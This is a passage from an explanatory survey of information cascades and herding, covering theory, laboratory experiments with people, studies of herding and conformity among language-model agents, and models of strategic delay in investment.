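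Chen (2026, *Herding with Multiple States*) found that starting beliefs can also affect whether people learn the truth or herd. With two states and finitely many options, wrong herds are possible either from every starting belief that rules out neither state or from none of them. But Chen constructed a case with three states in which the same signals and preferences lead to learning from some starting beliefs and to herding from others. This disproves a conjecture by Kartik and colleagues.

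Chen also showed that adding an option can help a group learn the right action. Suppose investors can buy an asset or leave it alone, and buying is profitable if the asset is underpriced or if it is overpriced in a bubble they can ride. They can then herd on buying even when the price is fair. If they can also sell, and selling is the best response to an overpriced asset, they learn the right action from any starting point. An investor with a very high reading now sells instead of buying, so a run of purchases becomes evidence against a bubble.

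The result depends on rare signals. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a fatter upper tail than a bell curve, no signal can multiply the odds that a price is fair rather than low by more than about 2.7. People can then wrongly herd on buying from any starting belief that gives every possibility some chance.

People can also stop learning from each other's choices when they want different things. Smith and Sørensen described "confounded learning", in which people with different tastes keep choosing differently, but the mix of choices no longer helps anyone tell which state is true.

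### Who sees whom

A few people who see nobody else can eventually lead those behind them to the right choice, even when signals are bounded. Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues (2011) proved in *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* that this works if such people keep turning up at random, but ever more rarely. Suppose the nth farmer has a 1 in n chance of seeing nobody and otherwise sees everyone ahead. Farmers who see nobody add new evidence, like the people who ignore the crowd in Peres and colleagues' model. On average, there are about seven of them in the first thousand and fourteen in the first million. That is enough to correct a wrong cascade eventually, but few enough that their own mistakes become a negligible share of the total.

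The result holds in full only if the farmers who see nobody are placed at random in the line. If their places were fixed, those farmers would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, however long the line became. Everyone else could still benefit from them, so the result would fail only by the strict standard that every late farmer's chance of error should approach zero.

The opposite arrangement is a small group that everyone watches. If all later farmers see only the first hundred, they can never learn more than those hundred choices reveal, however strong their own signals occasionally are. Acemoglu and colleagues found that, with unbounded signals, seeing someone recent is enough for learning to continue. A person who sees only the one just ahead can do as well as that person by copying, and slightly better by departing from that choice when their own signal is very strong, and these improvements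 add up along the line.

Whether a group does better when some people can't see earlier choices depends on the signals people get. Noguchi, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Information Aggregation and Social Networks*, compared ways of arranging who sees whom before a final person decides. In one of their examples, signals are right 90 per cent of the time and undecided people always take the same default option. The third of three people is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time if the second chose without seeing the first, and 6.4 per cent if the second saw the first. But when some signals prove the truth, it can be better for everyone to see everything, because someone who breaks a long run shows that they must have had strong evidence. As conclusive signals become more common, the group should keep fewer people from seeing the others' choices.

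People who see only recent choices can't tell how long a run has lasted. In *Informative Imitation* (Antić and Pei, 2026), each person sees how many of the last few people took a risky option. Some people know whether it pays off, some have such low costs that they always take it, and the rest must judge from those recent choices. If more of these uninformed people join a run, the run becomes better evidence that the option pays off, because imitation prolongs runs and a long run has had more chances to be broken by someone who knows the truth.

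Their formula shows how large the effect is when, for example, one person in five knows the truth, half have low costs, and each sees the last five choices. Five risky choices in a row then multiply the odds that the option pays by 2.5 if the uninformed people with high costs never join, and by 7.2 if they always do. The effect can reverse when people first hear of the option by seeing others take it, because imitation then also spreads awareness to people who would take it whether or not it pays. Imitation also wouldn't help the village, where nobody knows the truth outright.

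### Prices that move with the crowd

Following the crowd becomes less attractive in a market where each purchase raises the price, whereas the new seed costs the same however many farmers adopt it. Suppose an asset is worth 1 or 0 and its price always equals the social belief that it is worth 1. After two purchases based on signals that are right 70 per cent of the time, the price is 0.845. A trader with a good signal values the asset at 0.927 and buys, while one with a bad signal values it at 0.70 and sells. In the same position in the village, Carol would have adopted the seed whatever her signal.

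Avery and Zemsky showed in 1998 that competitive pricing prevents cascades when the asset is worth the same to everyone. A weaker kind of herding is still possible when there are more than two states. Traders may buy after seeing others buy, even though they would have sold on the same signal had they gone first. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite an estimate by Cipriani and Guarino, based on New York Stock Exchange data, that mistaken herding of this kind causes inefficiencies worth 4 per cent of an asset's value. Cascades can return if the asset is worth more to some people than to others, or if trading is costly, since at some point nobody's private information is worth the fee and trading stops.

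Many choices have no such price. Romano, in *Informational cascades in financial economics*, notes that cascades typically arise where prices are fixed from outside. US law, for example, requires a company first selling its shares to the public to charge all buyers one fixed price. Investors tend to apply for far more shares than are on offer or far fewer, and almost never for a number in between. Cascades set off by early buyers would produce this pattern, but so could obvious bargains and obvious failures.

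### Counting the same evidence twice

Eyster and Rabin asked what happens if people don't realize that others copy, and instead assume that each earlier choice reflects only that person's own signal. In the village, such naive farmers would make the same choices as careful ones, because both follow any option that leads by two. But after ten adoptions in a row, a careful farmer still counts only two good signals, whereas a naive one counts ten and puts the odds at almost 4,800 to 1 in favor of the new seed. One bad test result would be enough to break a cascade among careful farmers but would hardly affect one among naive farmers.

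Naive imitation also causes wrong herds where careful people would always learn the truth. Eyster and Rabin combined the most favourable conditions above, a full scale of choices and unbounded signals. The second person correctly adds their own signal to the first person's. The third treats the first two choices as separate evidence and so counts the first signal twice. The fourth counts it four times, and the tenth 256 times. If λ is the logarithm of the odds that a signal alone would give, then

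log-odds of person t = λ(t) + λ(t−1) + 2λ(t−2) + 4λ(t−3) + …

The first signal gets about half the total weight, so a misleading start can outweigh any amount of later evidence. In simulations with the unbounded readings described earlier, about 11 per cent of naive crowds became fully confident in the wrong answer. Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”*, repaired a gap in the proof that naive crowds always become certain of an answer, right or wrong, without changing the result.

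Careful people can be wrong often or wrong with great confidence, but not both. If the new seed is actually worse and the starting odds were even, then

P(a careful farmer becomes at least q sure that it is better) ≤ (1 − q)/q

A careful farmer therefore has at most a 1 in 99 chance of being 99 per cent sure of the wrong answer, whatever the signals and however much they see of others. Naive farmers exceed this limit because they treat repeated information as new evidence. They can end up worse off than if they had ignored everyone. When the loss is the fourth power of the distance from the right answer, a farmer who always chooses the midpoint loses 1/16, while naive farmers lose about 1/9 on average in the long run.

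Full naivety is an extreme assumption, and laboratory tests show how close people come to it. Bohren (2016) studied milder errors in a model where only some people see earlier choices. If people are roughly right about how common copying is, those who see earlier choices eventually choose correctly. If they greatly underestimate it, they may become certain of the wrong answer, and if they greatly overestimate it, they keep changing their minds.

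Discounting copied choices correctly is hard because it can mean counting an earlier choice as evidence against the option chosen. Suppose the second and third people each saw only the first person's choice, and a fourth sees all three. The fourth should count the second and third choices in favour of the options chosen, but count the first choice against its option, because the second and third choices each already reflect it and so count it twice. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) note that in almost every setting, rational people should imitate only to a limited extent and should often do the opposite of what some earlier people did.

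Overconfidence can have the opposite effect from naivety. If the first ten farmers overrate their own signals enough to ignore one another, their choices reveal ten signals to everyone behind them. But if every later farmer did the same, nobody would benefit from that information.

| Condition | Effect on correcting a wrong crowd | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choices vary smoothly with belief | Helps | Each choice reveals a signal |
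| Few options, or a scale that stops short | Hinders | Different beliefs lead to the same choice |
| Unbounded signals, with two states | Helps, sometimes very slowly | Someone eventually defies the crowd |
| Signals cost money or effort | Hinders | People copy instead of investigating |
| No signal can discredit a wrong action | Hinders | Nobody has reason enough to abandon it |
| A few people see nobody else | Helps | Their choices add independent evidence |
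| Everyone sees only the same early few | Hinders | Later evidence never spreads |
| Prices rise with demand | Helps | Following the crowd stops being a bargain |
| People count copied choices as fresh evidence | Hinders | Confidence grows without new information |

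## Do people and AI models herd in experiments?

Experimenters who assign the private signals can tell which subjects followed their own evidence and which set it aside. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, were the first to test cascades this way. In each round, they chose one of two urns out of sight, privately showed each of six subjects a ball from it, and asked them to guess the urn publicly, one after another. Each ball had a two-thirds chance of indicating the correct urn, and only correct guesses earned money.

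As in the village, two matching guesses at the start should lead everyone else to guess the same way. Anderson and Holt found that cascades formed in most of the rounds in which they could, but people followed the crowd less reliably than the theory predicts. Subjects in a cascade who drew a contrary ball went against the crowd more than a quarter of the time. Nearly 5 per cent of those whose ball agreed with the crowd also went against it, which the evidence could not justify.

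### What happens in longer lines

Six people are too few to show whether a cascade lasts, so Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran lines of 20 and 40 people at two Californian universities for *Self-correcting Information Cascades*. Each subject uncovered one of nine balls on a screen and earned a dollar for a correct guess and ten cents for a wrong one. Six of the nine balls had the urn's majority colour in some sessions, and five did in others.

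In theory, almost every line should have ended in a permanent cascade, but only 17 of the 206 lines of 20 people and 8 of the 116 lines of 40 did. When six of the nine balls matched, about half the lines had an unbroken cascade after the first six guesses, similar to the 64 per cent in 45 of Anderson and Holt's rounds. Only 13 per cent had one by the end of the line. Anderson and Holt's experiment may have made cascades look stable because it stopped so soon.

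Most cascades formed, broke and formed again, on average between three and eight times in a line. In 84 per cent of breaks, the person who broke the cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it, so a break was good evidence that the crowd might be wrong. People seem to have understood this, because three quarters of the guesses made right after a break matched the guesser's own ball.

After a wrong cascade broke, the next one was correct more than 21 per cent of the time, whereas a broken correct cascade was followed by a wrong one less than 6 per cent of the time. Choices therefore drifted towards the correct urn, but slowly, because nearly four in five broken wrong cascades formed again on the same wrong urn.

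Goeree and colleagues explain these cycles with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people make mistakes, make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, and know that others do the same. If someone thinks urn A is right with probability π, then

P(they choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(λ(1 − 2π)))

The number λ measures how closely people's choices follow the evidence. When λ is zero, people choose between the urns at random, and when it is large, they almost always pick the likelier urn.

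Suppose λ is 5, balls are right two times in three, and earlier guesses have put the odds on A at 4 to 1. Someone who draws a ball favouring B still thinks A has a two-thirds chance of being right, but guesses B 16 per cent of the time. Someone who draws a ball favouring A guesses B 2 per cent of the time. A guess of B cuts the odds on A by a factor of about 1.7, while each further guess of A raises them by about 5 per cent. Because every guess carries a little information, the social belief in this model eventually approaches the truth, even though the signals are bounded.

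Cascades lasted much longer when signals were more precise. The table gives the results for lines of 20, including one extra session in which a ball pointed to the right answer three times in four. The middle column assumes that the first two people's guesses revealed which balls they had drawn.

| Signal precision | Odds against a contrary ball after two matching guesses | Lines with an unbroken cascade |
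|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 1.25 to 1 | 5 of 116 |
| 2/3 | 2 to 1 | 12 of 90 |
| 3/4 | 3 to 1 | 28 of 30 |

The simple theory predicts hardly any difference between these rows, because a careful person follows the crowd whenever the odds favour doing so, even slightly. Real subjects apparently needed stronger odds before they followed.

### How much people trust their own evidence

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, estimated that margin by using the records of 13 experiments to work out how often following the crowd would have been the better choice in each situation subjects faced. The average subject went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were higher than 2 to 1. When going against their own signal was the better choice, subjects did so 44 per cent of the time.

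Part of this apparent stubbornness came from the method. Weizsäcker had used the balls that subjects drew to estimate how reliable their signals were, whereas the experimenters had told the subjects the true proportions. In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) repeated the analysis with the true proportions and a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions. They also simulated players who judged the odds correctly but chose with some random error, and showed that the original method made even these players look biased towards their own signals.

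The bias is smaller in the corrected figures, but it remains. People contradicted their own signal 60 per cent of the time when they should have, and followed it 92 per cent of the time when that was right. They switched once the odds against their signal reached about 1.6 to 1. Their mistakes cost them fairly little. They earned 87 per cent of what the best choices would have paid when they should have contradicted their signal, and 93 per cent when they should have followed it.

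Like the overconfident farmers, subjects with this bias lose a little themselves but reveal more of their signals to the people behind.

People also gather more evidence than the theory predicts. In *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory*, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004) charged subjects a small fee for a signal. If everyone reasons carefully, only the first person pays and the rest copy, but subjects bought more signals than that. Kübler and Weizsäcker attribute this to short chains of reasoning. To copy with confidence, the fourth person must work out what the third believed about the second, and subjects' inferences became much noisier with each such step.

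Still, people don't always discount copied choices correctly. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which four people chose at once in each period, after seeing the choices from earlier periods. Careful subjects would have treated some of those earlier choices as evidence against the option chosen. The subjects rarely did so, and on average they would have done much better by ignoring everyone else.

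People can thus give others' choices too little weight in a simple sequence and too much in a more complicated one. Both results make sense if people treat every choice they see as modest evidence, regardless of what it was based on. They would then underweight two choices that reveal two signals and overweight a dozen that repeat the same few signals. This error is milder than the full naivety in the theory, but it causes harm in the same kind of setting.

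### Groups that guess again and again

The subjects in these lines each chose once, but committees, firms and neighbours usually watch one another over a long period. Agranov and colleagues put people in groups of eight who guessed the colour of an urn 20 times, receiving a new ball after each guess. Each ball had a 60 per cent chance of matching the urn's colour. At the end of a session, the experimenters picked one guess at random and paid $20 if it was correct and $5 if not. They divided the 606 subjects among several treatments, which differed in what people could see of the rest of their group.

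In one treatment everyone saw all eight people's balls. In another they also saw everyone's past guesses, and chose correctly about 5 per cent more often, even though the guesses added no information beyond the balls and might have encouraged blind copying.

The reason seems to be that people count badly. Even after a single round, with only eight balls to count, about 84 per cent of subjects picked the majority colour. When the tally was close, subjects relied on the group's guesses and picked the better-supported colour 79 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for those who saw only balls. When the tally was lopsided, they mostly ignored others' guesses. Imitation here corrected counting errors, a benefit left out of models that assume people are perfectly careful. The sessions without visible guesses all took place online. Half of those with visible guesses took place in a laboratory,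 but their results were very similar to those of the online sessions with visible guesses.

In the treatment closest to a cascade, people saw their own balls and the others' guesses, but not the others' balls. These groups did better than people working alone, and by round 13 they were correct more often than people working alone were in round 20. They did worse than groups who could see every ball.

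In this treatment, where only guesses were visible, groups of eight did not do measurably better than groups of four. Careful players would have reached 90 per cent correct in the last round in the larger groups and 86 per cent in the smaller. When both balls and guesses were visible, the groups of eight were right about 10 per cent more often. Guesses that agree with the group can hide the extra members' evidence when the balls are not visible.

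### Kidneys that others have refused

In 2010, Juanjuan Zhang studied a case with far higher stakes, the American waiting list for donated kidneys. Patients are offered each kidney in turn, so someone further down the list can infer that those ahead refused it, but doesn't learn why. Zhang found that patients took earlier refusals as a sign of poor quality and became more likely to refuse too, which led to poor use of scarce organs.

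An earlier patient may have refused a kidney for a personal reason, such as a bad match, that doesn't matter to anyone else. To separate the effect of seeing refusals from the effect of knowing the reasons for them, Zhang estimated a model of patients' decisions and simulated what they would have done if earlier patients had shared their concerns. In the simulation, patients made better use of the kidneys. This conclusion depends on the model, because patients would also repeatedly refuse a kidney without copying each other if it had a defect that doctors could see but the data left out.

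### Hit songs in parallel worlds

A field study can observe only one history, so it cannot show whether different early choices would have led the crowd to a different outcome. Salganik, Dodds and Watts avoided this problem in 2006 with the Music Lab, an online market of 48 songs by unknown bands. They assigned participants to separate "worlds" with the same songs. Participants in eight of these worlds could see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song, while those in a ninth, the independent world, could not. Participants typically listened to three or four songs and chose which to download.

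The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a random grid and then in a list with the most downloaded at the top. Showing download counts made success more unequal and less predictable, especially in the ranked list. A song that few people chose in the independent world could become a hit in a world with visible counts because it happened to get downloads early.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, recalculated the original results to compare people with AI models. The correlation between songs' shares of downloads in the influenced worlds and their shares in the independent world was 0.74 with the random grid and 0.56 with the ranked list. A correlation of 1 would mean the shares rose and fell exactly in line. The choices of the first 30 people predicted later popularity better than the independent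 world did in the ranked list, but much worse in the grid.

The human crowds also moved back towards their independent tastes. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's song ranking with the ranking in the independent world. In 15 of the 16 influenced worlds, the later half matched the independent ranking more closely. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 in the grid and from 0.58 to 0.66 in the list.

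### The same experiment with AI models

For their own experiment, Hashemi and colleagues replaced the listeners with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They tested 13 models, each in its own population. Every agent in a population was a fresh run of the same model, with an assigned age, gender, country and taste in music. The songs were new, so that they could not have been in any model's training data. Each agent saw 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics instead of hearing the music, and decided which of the four to recommend.

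Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 influenced worlds of 720, for a total of 168,480 agents across all models. In half of the influenced worlds, agents saw how many recommendations each song had, with the titles in random order. Hashemi and colleagues call this weak influence. In the other half, which they call strong influence, agents saw the counts with the titles in order of popularity. All counts started at zero, so any herding had to come from the agents' own choices.

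They measured the distance from independent judgment with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(i) × log(p(i) / q(i))

where p(i) is song i's share of recommendations in an influenced world and q(i) is its share in the independent world. It is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. A song that goes from 2 to 20 per cent contributes 0.46 to the sum.

Every model's recommendations moved away from its independent judgment under both kinds of influence. On average, the models diverged about nine times as far as people did under weak influence and four times as far under strong influence. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, diverged less than the others. The other models diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. OpenAI's GPT-5, a reasoning model, came close to the human figure under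 strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, diverged more than eight times as far as people did.

The ninefold gap probably overstates the difference between models and people. Even without influence, the models concentrated their recommendations on fewer songs than people did. Many songs therefore started from a tiny share, and the divergence rises sharply when such songs gain share. A song that goes from 0.2 to 20 per cent adds 0.92 to the divergence, twice as much as one that goes from 2 to 20 per cent.

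A second measure, unpredictability, does not have this weakness. It is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds with the same model and the same kind of influence. The non-reasoning models were more than twice as unpredictable as people. The reasoning models were only slightly more unpredictable than people on average, and under strong influence three of the five were slightly less so. There is therefore strong evidence that the weaker models herd more than people, but little evidence that the best ones do.

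Models with higher scores on a general index of ability herded less. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the second figure narrowly missed statistical significance. The more capable models also tend to be the reasoning ones, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of ability from that of reasoning. Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to be harder to sway on simple tasks like this one, but say that harder tasks, or agents that can talk to and reward one another, might make models easier to sway.

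Early choices affected the models more than they affected people. Under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than choices in the independent world did for all 13 models. With Gemma 3 4B, the song shares of the remaining 690 agents had a correlation of 0.998 with the first 30 agents' shares and 0.12 with the independent world's. Those 690 agents in each world had almost no effect on which songs became most popular.

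The AI populations did not reliably correct themselves either. Some worlds moved back towards the independent ranking in the second half and others moved further away, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. This held even though some of the models herded no more than people did. The populations might have recovered in longer runs, since 720 agents is a short history for a system that could make millions of choices.

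The two experiments also gave people and agents different tasks. People heard music, chose how many songs to sample and downloaded what they liked, whereas the agents read lyrics, sampled exactly four songs and made recommendations. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents sample 12 songs, herding weakened, though the pattern across models stayed the same. People also tended to pick songs near the top of any list, even a random one, while most models did not. Some of the human herding in the ranked list may therefore have come from a habit of starting at the top. If so, the comparison overstates how much people were influenced by popularity.

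### Why taste is a poor test for cascades

Neither version of the Music Lab can show that anyone was in a cascade in the strict sense, because download or recommendation counts do not reveal anyone's own evidence.

Matters of taste also have no correct answer, so a crowd can't be wrong about them. The independent world shows what a population likes when nobody can see anyone else's choices, and "self-correction" in these experiments means a return to that ranking. Someone who downloads a popular song to talk about it with friends has not made a mistake. An agent deciding what to recommend to others might reasonably treat a high count as evidence of what others like.

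Popularity can also steer attention. If people don't open a song because its count is low, they never find out whether it is good, much like the village where farmers will not pay for a signal. Hashemi and colleagues' agents also saw the counts while they judged the lyrics, so popularity could influence both what they read and what they recommended.

Parallel worlds give direct evidence of path dependence. Different songs won in different worlds, even though the songs and the kind of population were the same and the worlds differed only in the early choices people happened to make. Cascade theory predicts this, but so does any other mechanism that makes popular songs more popular.

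Tests with a right answer come closer to the theory. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) reports how nine models combined one private clue with the opinions of one to three advisers in medical, legal and investment cases. The prompts stated how reliable each clue and adviser was. A model that followed Bayes' rule would give every piece of evidence a weight of one. In the medical and investment cases, where clues and advisers were right about two times in three or slightly more, the models gave all the evidence too little weight. In the legal cases, where both were right only 55 per cent of the time, the models gave advisers a weight above 1.55 and their own clue a weight of 0.81.

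The prompts fixed the advisers' opinions in advance, so the models had no copying to discount and no cascade could build up. But the legal weights suggest what might happen if such models chose in turn. One adviser would outweigh a model's own clue, so the second model would tend to copy the first, and so would every model after that. Every choice would then depend on the first model's signal, and the whole line would be wrong 45 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent in the village with signals of the same quality. People in urn experiments tend instead to hold on to their own evidence, which keeps breaking cascades.

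## What happens when each can wait for others to act first?

Diners and farmers in a queue have to choose when their turn comes, but in most of life people can wait, and they may learn from what others do in the meantime. *Do Informational Cascades Happen with Non-myopic Agents?* (2019) raises the possibility that wrong herds arise only because models force people to choose at a fixed moment. The alternative, which economists call endogenous timing, lets each person choose when to act as well as what to do.

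Waiting is most valuable when an action is hard to undo. For example, a firm cannot get back the money it spends on a factory, but if it waits, it can still build next year. Waiting also delays any profit. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that whoever acts early gives everyone else information for free, so people may wait longer than is good for the group.

### Two firms and one project

Two firms are each considering the same kind of project, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Investing gains 1 if it is good and loses 1.2 if it is bad. Each firm has a private signal that is right 60 per cent of the time, and neither firm's profit depends on whether the other invests. A firm with a good signal that invests at once expects

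0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.12

A firm with a bad signal never invests, because investing is worthwhile only if the project has at least a 54.5 per cent chance of being good. Even if the firm sees the other one invest, the two signals cancel, so the project has only a 50 per cent chance of being good and loses 0.1 on average.

A firm with a good signal might still prefer to wait one period and see what the other does. Suppose a profit made next period is worth 0.9 of the same profit today, a figure that economists call the discount factor. Suppose also that the other firm, if its signal is good, invests at once with probability λ. Given one good signal, the chance that the other firm has one too is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 per cent. Two good signals make the project 69.2 per cent likely to be good, and investing is then worth 0.323. If λ is high, a firm that sees no investment drops the project, so

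value of waiting = 0.9 × 0.52λ × 0.323 = 0.151λ

If the other firm were certain to invest on a good signal, waiting would be worth 0.151, which is more than the 0.12 from investing at once. But if both firms were certain to wait, neither would learn anything and each would do better to invest at once. When the firms behave alike, the only stable outcome is for a firm with a good signal to be indifferent between investing and waiting. That happens when λ, the probability that such a firm invests at once, is 0.12/0.151, or about 0.79.

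When both signals are good, both firms invest immediately 63 per cent of the time, and 33 per cent of the time one invests and the other follows a period later. In the remaining 4 per cent, both wait. Each then takes the other's waiting as mildly bad news and lowers its estimate from 60 to 53.5 per cent, just under the 54.5 per cent it needs to invest. Neither ever invests, although their joint evidence favours the project and each would have expected to gain 0.323.

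Being able to watch each other doesn't make the firms richer. A firm with a good signal is indifferent between investing and waiting, so it expects to earn 0.12, the same as if it couldn't see the other firm. The cost of delay cancels out the benefit of learning. If delay were more costly, with a discount factor below about 0.71, both firms would invest immediately on a good signal.

### Why more firms can mean less investment

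Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, analysed this problem for any number of firms. In their model, an unknown number of firms have an opportunity to invest, and more of them have one when returns are high. A firm's opportunity is therefore good news about returns, like a good signal in the two-firm example, but other firms learn of it only when the firm invests. The model can describe a recession in which firms begin to see profitable projects, but each would like others to test the recovery by investing first.

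Chamley and Gale found that, beyond a certain point, adding firms only adds to the number who wait. A firm in a larger market can learn more by waiting, so each is less willing to go first, which offsets the larger number of firms. If thousands of firms faced the project above, an average of about 0.8 firms would invest in the first period if the project was good, and about 0.5 if it was bad. There would be a 44 per cent chance that no firm invested in a good project in the first period, in which case none ever would. With two firms that chance is 27 per cent, even though they have far less evidence between them.

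If a firm invests, the remaining firms reconsider, and the cycle repeats until the market either surges or collapses. Investment stays tiny for a while because only a few firms reveal anything in each period. Once a noticeable fraction has invested, the rest can work out almost exactly how many good signals there are, so they act on nearly complete information.

Faster reactions make collapse more likely. The length of a period in the model is the time it takes to see what others did and respond to it, and when that time is short, waiting costs little. Ohio State University's lecture notes on the paper, also called *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, show that with very many firms and almost costless waiting, hardly any money goes into bad projects. The size of the opposite error follows from the two-firm numbers. A firm with a good signal still expects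 only 0.12. If it never loses money on a bad project, all of that must come from the 60 per cent chance that the project is good, multiplied by the chance that a surge then occurs and by the gain of 1:

0.12 = 0.6 × P(surge if the project is good) × 1

The chance of a surge is therefore 20 per cent, and firms abandon a good project four times out of five. If the same firms had to choose in a fixed order, they would end up in an investment cascade 47 per cent of the time when the project was good and 21 per cent of the time when it was bad. Firms that are free to wait almost never pile into a bad project, but they abandon good ones much more often.

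Herding disappears when each period is very long. If there are thousands of firms and the period is long enough to put the discount factor below 0.2, every firm with a good signal invests at once, because even perfect information would come too late to be worth waiting for. About 60 per cent of firms then invest if the project is good and 40 per cent if it is bad, so anyone who sees the count afterwards can tell which it is.

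The same bias towards inaction appears in later models of other settings. Murto and Välimäki (2013), in *Delay and Information Aggregation in Stopping Games with Private Information*, studied a large group of investors who must work out the best time to invest. Their beliefs converge on the truth, but too late for them to benefit fully. Peck and Yang (2009), in *Investment Cycles, Strategic Delay, and Self-Reversing Cascades*, let returns rise and fall over time. In their model, cascades of investing and of not investing both eventually correct themselves, but when firms can wait, the cascades of investing are shorter and the recessions are longer.

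### Letting someone go first

Much of the loss comes from both firms using the same strategy. If they could agree in advance which would go first, the leader would invest at once on a good signal and expect a payoff of 0.12, while the follower would wait and expect 0.151. Neither would want to change, because the follower gains from waiting and the leader would learn nothing by waiting for a follower that does nothing until the leader has moved. The follower is better off than when both use the same strategy, and the leader is no worse off.

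Wang (2011), in *Dynamic Equilibrium Bunching*, extended this idea to larger groups. In the first period, a few players act on their own signals while everyone else waits, regardless of their signals. If enough of the first group invest, everyone else follows. If too few do, nobody else ever invests. If the number is in between, another small group acts on its signals. Each group must be small enough that its members don't prefer to wait and watch one another, but large enough that outsiders find it worth waiting to see what it does.

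How people read the early figures then depends on how many players were deciding whether to buy. In Wang's example, five purchases among a thousand players are a very good sign about the product if only five players were deciding. An onlooker who assumed that the other 995 had considered and rejected it would take the same figure as a bad sign.

As long as players with bad signals cannot invest, any arrangement of this kind does better than having everyone hesitate with the same probability, but it is still far from ideal. With the numbers used here, the first group is a single firm however large the market, so one misleading signal stops a good project 40 per cent of the time. Wang showed that in a version of the model with only two periods, the groups are smaller than would be best for everyone. The players also have to agree on who goes first. Small differences in patience or risk tolerance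 can help them coordinate by making one order better than all the others.

Firms can also leave the research to others. *Strategic investment evaluation* (Kirpalani and Madsen, 2023) models two firms that choose both how quickly to investigate a project and when to invest. Each has reason to let the other investigate, and to delay investing after good news. Here too, the two firms earn the most in total under an arrangement in which they behave differently.

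### Waiting for the best-informed

When people's evidence differs in quality, those with better evidence can end up acting first. In *Strategic Delay and the Onset of Investment Cascades*, Zhang (1997) assumed that people choose between two investments and that only they know how precise their own signal is. Someone with a very precise signal has little to learn from others, so they lose more by waiting than they gain. Each person has a limit on how long they will wait, and that limit is shorter for people with more precise signals.

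As time passes and nobody acts, everyone can infer that nobody has a signal above a certain precision. Eventually the person with the most precise signal acts. Everyone else now knows that this person's signal is more precise than their own, so they all copy immediately.

The whole rush therefore depends on one signal, though it is the best in the group. If a hundred people have precisions spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, the best-informed person is right about 90 per cent of the time, so about one rush in ten goes the wrong way. If all their precisions are close to 0.6, about four in ten go the wrong way.

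Cartwright (2015), in *Strategic delay and information cascades*, corrected part of this result. In Zhang's setting, people still delay strategically, but a cascade follows the first move only if the cost of investing is relatively extreme. A first move after a long wait therefore does not guarantee that everyone else will stop using their own evidence.

The order in which people act also gives them a reason to stay imperfectly informed. In the model of financial analysts in *Essay on Analyst Herding* (Aghamolla, 2016), those with more precise information forecast earlier. Analysts always choose to remain imperfectly informed, even when more information is free, because a less informed analyst can expect others to go first.

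Such games can end in either a rush or slower learning. In *Social Learning with Endogenous Timing*, Hauser, Murto and Välimäki (2023) found two equilibria in a game with many players and bounded signals. In one, everyone copies the first person to act, and the group decides quickly but often wrongly. In the other, the most confident players act one by one at random moments, each move may set off a wave of others, and the group eventually learns the truth. Information has to be either slow or imprecise, because if people expected a lot of good information soon, they would all wait for it and nobody would provide it.

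Their formula gives the length of the delay in a symmetrical case. If the strongest signal makes its holder sure with probability γ, and delay costs a fraction r of the payoff per year, the truth comes out at a rate of

rγ / (1 − γ)² per year

With r at 10 per cent and γ at 0.6, the average wait is about 2.7 years. With γ at 0.8 it is six months, because confident people lose more by waiting and so act sooner. The less confident players who act later benefit from the waiting, but the most confident players, who supply the information, gain nothing from it.

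Grenadier (1999), in *Information Revelation through Option Exercise*, applied similar reasoning to office buildings, exploratory oil wells and research on new drugs. The right to start such a project is an option because its owner can choose whether to use it. Investors in the model all know the project's current value, but they have private signals of varying accuracy about how fast that value will grow. An investor who goes ahead while others wait reveals an optimistic signal. If two investors with accurate signals go ahead, everyone else follows regardless of their own signals.

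### When the timing itself is informative

People who make the same choice at nearly the same time may be using their information well. *Endogenous Timing and the Clustering of Agents' Decisions* (Gul and Lundholm, 1995) models people who each know part of a total and want to forecast it accurately without waiting too long. For a wide range of penalties for delay, those with the most extreme information act first. The others learn from these early forecasts, and everyone learns from how much time passes before the first one.

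A simple game that Ziegelmeyer and co-authors used in 2005 shows how this works. Two people each receive a whole number from −4 to 4 and have to guess whether the sum is positive or negative. Someone with a 4 can safely say "positive" in the first round, because the other number cannot outweigh it. If nobody guesses in the first round, neither number is 4 or −4, so someone with a 3 can safely say "positive" in the second. If their partner has −2, the partner then knows that the sum is 1 and also says "positive". To an onlooker, the partner would seem to be copying despite having a negative number, but the answer is correct and takes both numbers into account.

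This works because the delay shows how strong each number is, which a choice between two options would not show by itself. In the experiment, the timing was less precise. Many people with a 3 guessed in the first round, as though they had a 4, so their partners could not tell a 3 from a 4.

### Long calm, then sudden exit

Delay affects leaving as well as joining. Caplin and Leahy (1994), in *Business as Usual, Market Crashes, and Wisdom after the Fact*, described a market with three stages. At first everyone sticks to a routine, and what they learn stays private. Eventually the bad news becomes strong enough that some leave. Their departure reveals information, and the rest of the market reacts.

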